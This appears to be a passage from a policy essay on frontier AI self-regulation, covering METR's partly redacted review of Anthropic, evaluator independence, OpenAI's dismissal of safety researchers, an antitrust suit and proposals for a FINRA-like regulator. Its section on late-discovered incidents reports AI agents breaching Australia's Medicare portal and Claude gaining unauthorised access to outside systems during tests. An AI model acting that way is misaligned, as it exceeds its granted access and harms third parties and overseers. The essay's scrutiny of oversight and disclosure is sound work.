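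METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public got the conclusion without most of that evidence. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But a company protecting its commercial secrets would say the same thing, and readers cannot tell the two motives apart.

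The redactions mattered because the companion review concerned one of Anthropic's own limits. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

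Anthropic chose the threshold, measured itself against it, and published the more reassuring description of the result. Without METR, nobody outside the company would have known how close the measurement was to the threshold.

Outside review has already changed what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. This compares well with TRUSTe, which checked the NAI's ad networks and whose public reports shrank over time. METR may also disclose that a company has redacted something and whether its findings depend on the redacted material, which TRUSTe never did.

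### How independent the evaluators are

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The following month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started, and that the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess. By October six METR employees had company equipment and desks, though Anthropic could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

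Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

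The last objection is the strongest, because it would hold even if METR's staff knew nobody at Anthropic. Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, and the only consequence would be embarrassment, whereas a bank has no power to dismiss its supervisors. The social ties matter less when an evaluator publishes criticism as blunt as METR's, but the next evaluator may be less blunt.

SAFA could create another conflict of interest, since it is meant to approve auditors. If METR's founder, Beth Barnes, became a scientific adviser to SAFA while METR was auditing SAFA's members, she would be helping to set the standard for her own organisation's work.

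### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

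The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, but the two are less contradictory than they sound, because a researcher can break a confidentiality policy while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The problem is that OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the punishment. Ten days earlier, it had signed the Joint Commitment, which promises the staff who oversee models enough authority to do their job. No industry body had a procedure for hearing the researchers' complaint.

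Thomas's design deals with this problem better than any of the companies' plans. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might hold a licence issued by the self-regulator and would form a committee that could contact its board directly. Officers who lost their jobs would keep their licences and could use them at another company. Lawyers and actuaries have professional bodies like this to support them when an employer pressures them, but most AI safety researchers do not.

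### Incidents that came to light late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

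OpenAI may have taken some of the three months to notice the breach. Noticing was certainly the difficulty at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment online.

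Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting files to share with METR, staff found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found nothing else as serious.

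A break-in went unnoticed for seven months at a company that was recording everything, until preparations for an outside review exposed it. This is the best evidence so far that outside review improves a company's own checks, even before the reviewers have read anything. The case also shows a limit to relying on outside firms, because one evaluation partner had built the tests behind all four incidents.

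These events support the conclusion about slow rule-making. SAFA's planned incident-reporting rules did not yet exist in early December, and the White House task force did not tell developers to report incidents until October. The harm came before the rule, as it did in Japan, where exchanges capped online storage after the Coincheck theft.

It is harder to judge whether frontier AI bodies show the pattern of founder misconduct. Both companies at the centre of every industry plan had models that broke into other organisations' computers. But their industry bodies had no rule against it at the time, no court has ruled on the class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody has suggested that executives wanted the break-ins to happen. By contrast, the crypto exchange Gemini settled a case in which a court found that it had made false or misleading statements to its regulator.

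One episode on Calvin's list comes closer. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that the faulty set-up explained its incidents better than any misaligned goals in the model did. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the matter better. The industry also deserves some credit for candour. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic published alarming facts it had no duty to disclose, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

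### Whether the threat of law is fading

The NAI's membership shrank after 2000 as the Federal Trade Commission's attention faded, and grew again when that attention returned. The AI companies' promises have also followed Washington's attention. In February 2026, after the prospect of binding federal rules had receded, Anthropic narrowed its promise to stop training. The companies signed the Joint Commitment after June's export controls and September's public alarm.

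Pressure was therefore still high in December, and nobody knows how the companies will behave when it drops. The auditor and board deadlines in December and January will give an early but weak indication.

Companies can also weaken the threat of regulation themselves. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz found it stronger than an existing federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and pointed to its support for California's law when doing so was politically risky. Britain's peer-to-peer lenders likewise asked sincerely for a law and got a light one. Anthropic's record is closer to theirs than to that of Australia's buy now, pay later industry, which offered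 its code as the answer to calls for legislation.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, three days after OpenAI confirmed the talks that led to SAFA, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

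The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is proving that the companies agreed to slow down. An executive's statement that the whole industry should slow down is not in itself an agreement with a competitor, and American law lets each company slow down alone. The plaintiffs have a stronger claim of harm than X had when it sued over GARM. X sold advertising space and could not show an injury to competition, but the plaintiffs are subscribers, and competition law is meant to protect customers who get slower improvements for the same monthly fee. If the companies did sign a joint limit on the pace of development, a court could easily see it as a limit on output, and American courts have not accepted safety as an excuse for one.

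Other rules carry less risk. Companies that share a method for testing models still compete on everything else. A list of approved auditors is riskier, because members who refused to work with anyone off the list would be jointly refusing to deal with those auditors, much as the gas utilities did in the 1961 burner case.

The White House's role gives the companies little protection from antitrust liability. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves, which resembles the Indonesian regulator's unwritten request for a price cap. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for price fixing, although they argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their programme. A later administration that disliked SAFA would not be bound by this one's encouragement.

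Whether the companies need a formal exemption is disputed. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports. It would give little protection to an agreed pause, since it binds neither private plaintiffs nor the judges who hear their claims for triple damages.

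The defendants can pay for a long defence, unlike GARM, which closed two days after X sued. A small shared body such as SAFA is easier to shut down with a lawsuit, because its members, like GARM's, might each prefer to fund their own lawyers.

### The argument over an AI self-regulator

Supporters of a compulsory self-regulator first point to free riding. An early Lawfare article in favor of one argues that effective AI regulation has to solve the collective action problem, and cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Supporters' other argument is speed. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". A year later, its *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) concluded that such a body might be right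 for frontier AI because ordinary federal rule-making is so much slower than the technology.

Thomas treats industry capture of the regulator as a serious risk. A candidate for an independent seat on the board he proposes would need majorities of both the industry members and the sitting independent members, so neither group could pack the board. He also expects rivalry between companies to help, because every rule burdens some developers more than others and some company will therefore always gain from strict enforcement.

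The earlier cases give that last argument little support. The British lenders' association announced no penalty when RateSetter broke its disclosure rules, although the other members competed with RateSetter for the same savers. Rivals often cannot see one another's internal practices, and each may expect to need leniency later. The supervising agency Thomas describes is a better safeguard because it could step in if the self-regulator failed to act.

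Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, accept that a body like FINRA could work but worry about who would fund it. They compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They would have people funded entirely from outside the industry define "safe", and spend the companies' money on shared testing tools. That is stricter than Thomas's levy on computing power, which is less neutral than it looks because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell much of that power and also build frontier models.

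They also question how well the FINRA model fits AI. Developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. FINRA's inspectors check records against settled accounting rules, while the science of testing frontier models is unsettled and a certificate can go out of date when the model changes. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said of METR's work at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An AI tester holding unreleased models from every laboratory would also be a prime target for foreign spies, whereas no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret.

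Wheeler is more sceptical of the whole approach in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings Institution), and stresses that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. The earlier cases support him where companies' financial interests conflicted with the public's, as with affordability checks in Australia. They support him less clearly on supervised bodies such as FINRA, which go well beyond industry self-regulation.

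The constitutional objection is a problem for supporters because it gets stronger as the body gains power. If Morgan's argument about appointments is right, an AI copy of FINRA would be unconstitutional, as would FINRA itself. The Cato Institute commentary makes a more moderate argument that is harder to answer. A private body that can block a model's release needs close government control to be lawful, but that control brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school reaches a similar view, writing of "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers" in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

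Cato's remedy is to have several specialised private bodies test models for particular dangers, each under the agency that already handles that danger, such as the health department for biological risks. Government would decide whether to punish a company or stop a release. Separating testing from enforcement is sensible, but dividing the work by subject suits AI less well. A general-purpose model would need to pass several bodies at once, and no existing agency has expertise in misalignment, the danger METR was least confident Anthropic could detect.

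### How far the comparison holds

The cases in this history were chosen partly because they went wrong, which makes the failure patterns look more fatal than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 industry bodies failed, and 18 of those 20 checked themselves. If 48 of the 80 survivors also checked themselves, then 18 of the 66 bodies that did so failed, or about 27%. A list of failures would leave out the 48 survivors that checked themselves, so readers couldn't calculate that rate from it.

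The board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) consists mostly of utility executives, and Japan's crypto association borrowed staff from its members, yet both bodies are still working, with a public regulator watching them. For frontier AI, the patterns are therefore better read as weaknesses that somebody outside has to make up for.

Having few firms mostly helps. In the ten-firm example, each firm spent 3 million to create 10 million of benefit and got back only 1 million. If three firms shared the 10 million equally, each would get back 3.3 million and would comply whatever the others did. With six firms, each would get back 1.7 million, and free riding would be profitable again. SAFA has three planned members and the Joint Commitment has six signatories. However, this calculation leaves out losses from falling behind competitors, which could far exceed a frontier developer's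 safety budget. INPO's members, by contrast, faced little competition from one another. Three companies could also more easily agree on rules that suit themselves, and would be an obvious target for an antitrust suit.

The state has a much larger interest in AI than it had in cookies or peer-to-peer loans. AI bodies are therefore less likely to fade away unnoticed, as the Virtual Commodity Association did, and a government able to impose real penalties is already paying attention. That interest also exposes the rules to politics and secrecy, as the June export controls did. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and buys their products for defence, may not want those companies inspected closely.

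The strongest reason not to rely on the industry's own rules is that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm. Most of the earlier failures could be at least partly repaired. DMM Bitcoin replaced its customers' stolen coins, and Britain tightened its lending rules after Lendy collapsed. Codes in those industries could stay weak for years while parliaments learned from the losses, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Britain took two years and eight months to move from the lenders' code to regulation. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held for the whole industry, the same delay would now contain more than five years of AI progress at the earlier pace.

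The danger should also make the companies more careful, since an accident at one laboratory could ruin all of them. The same fear was a major reason INPO worked. But AI companies have a reason to rush that utilities lacked, because a utility gained nothing by starting up a reactor a month before its neighbour.
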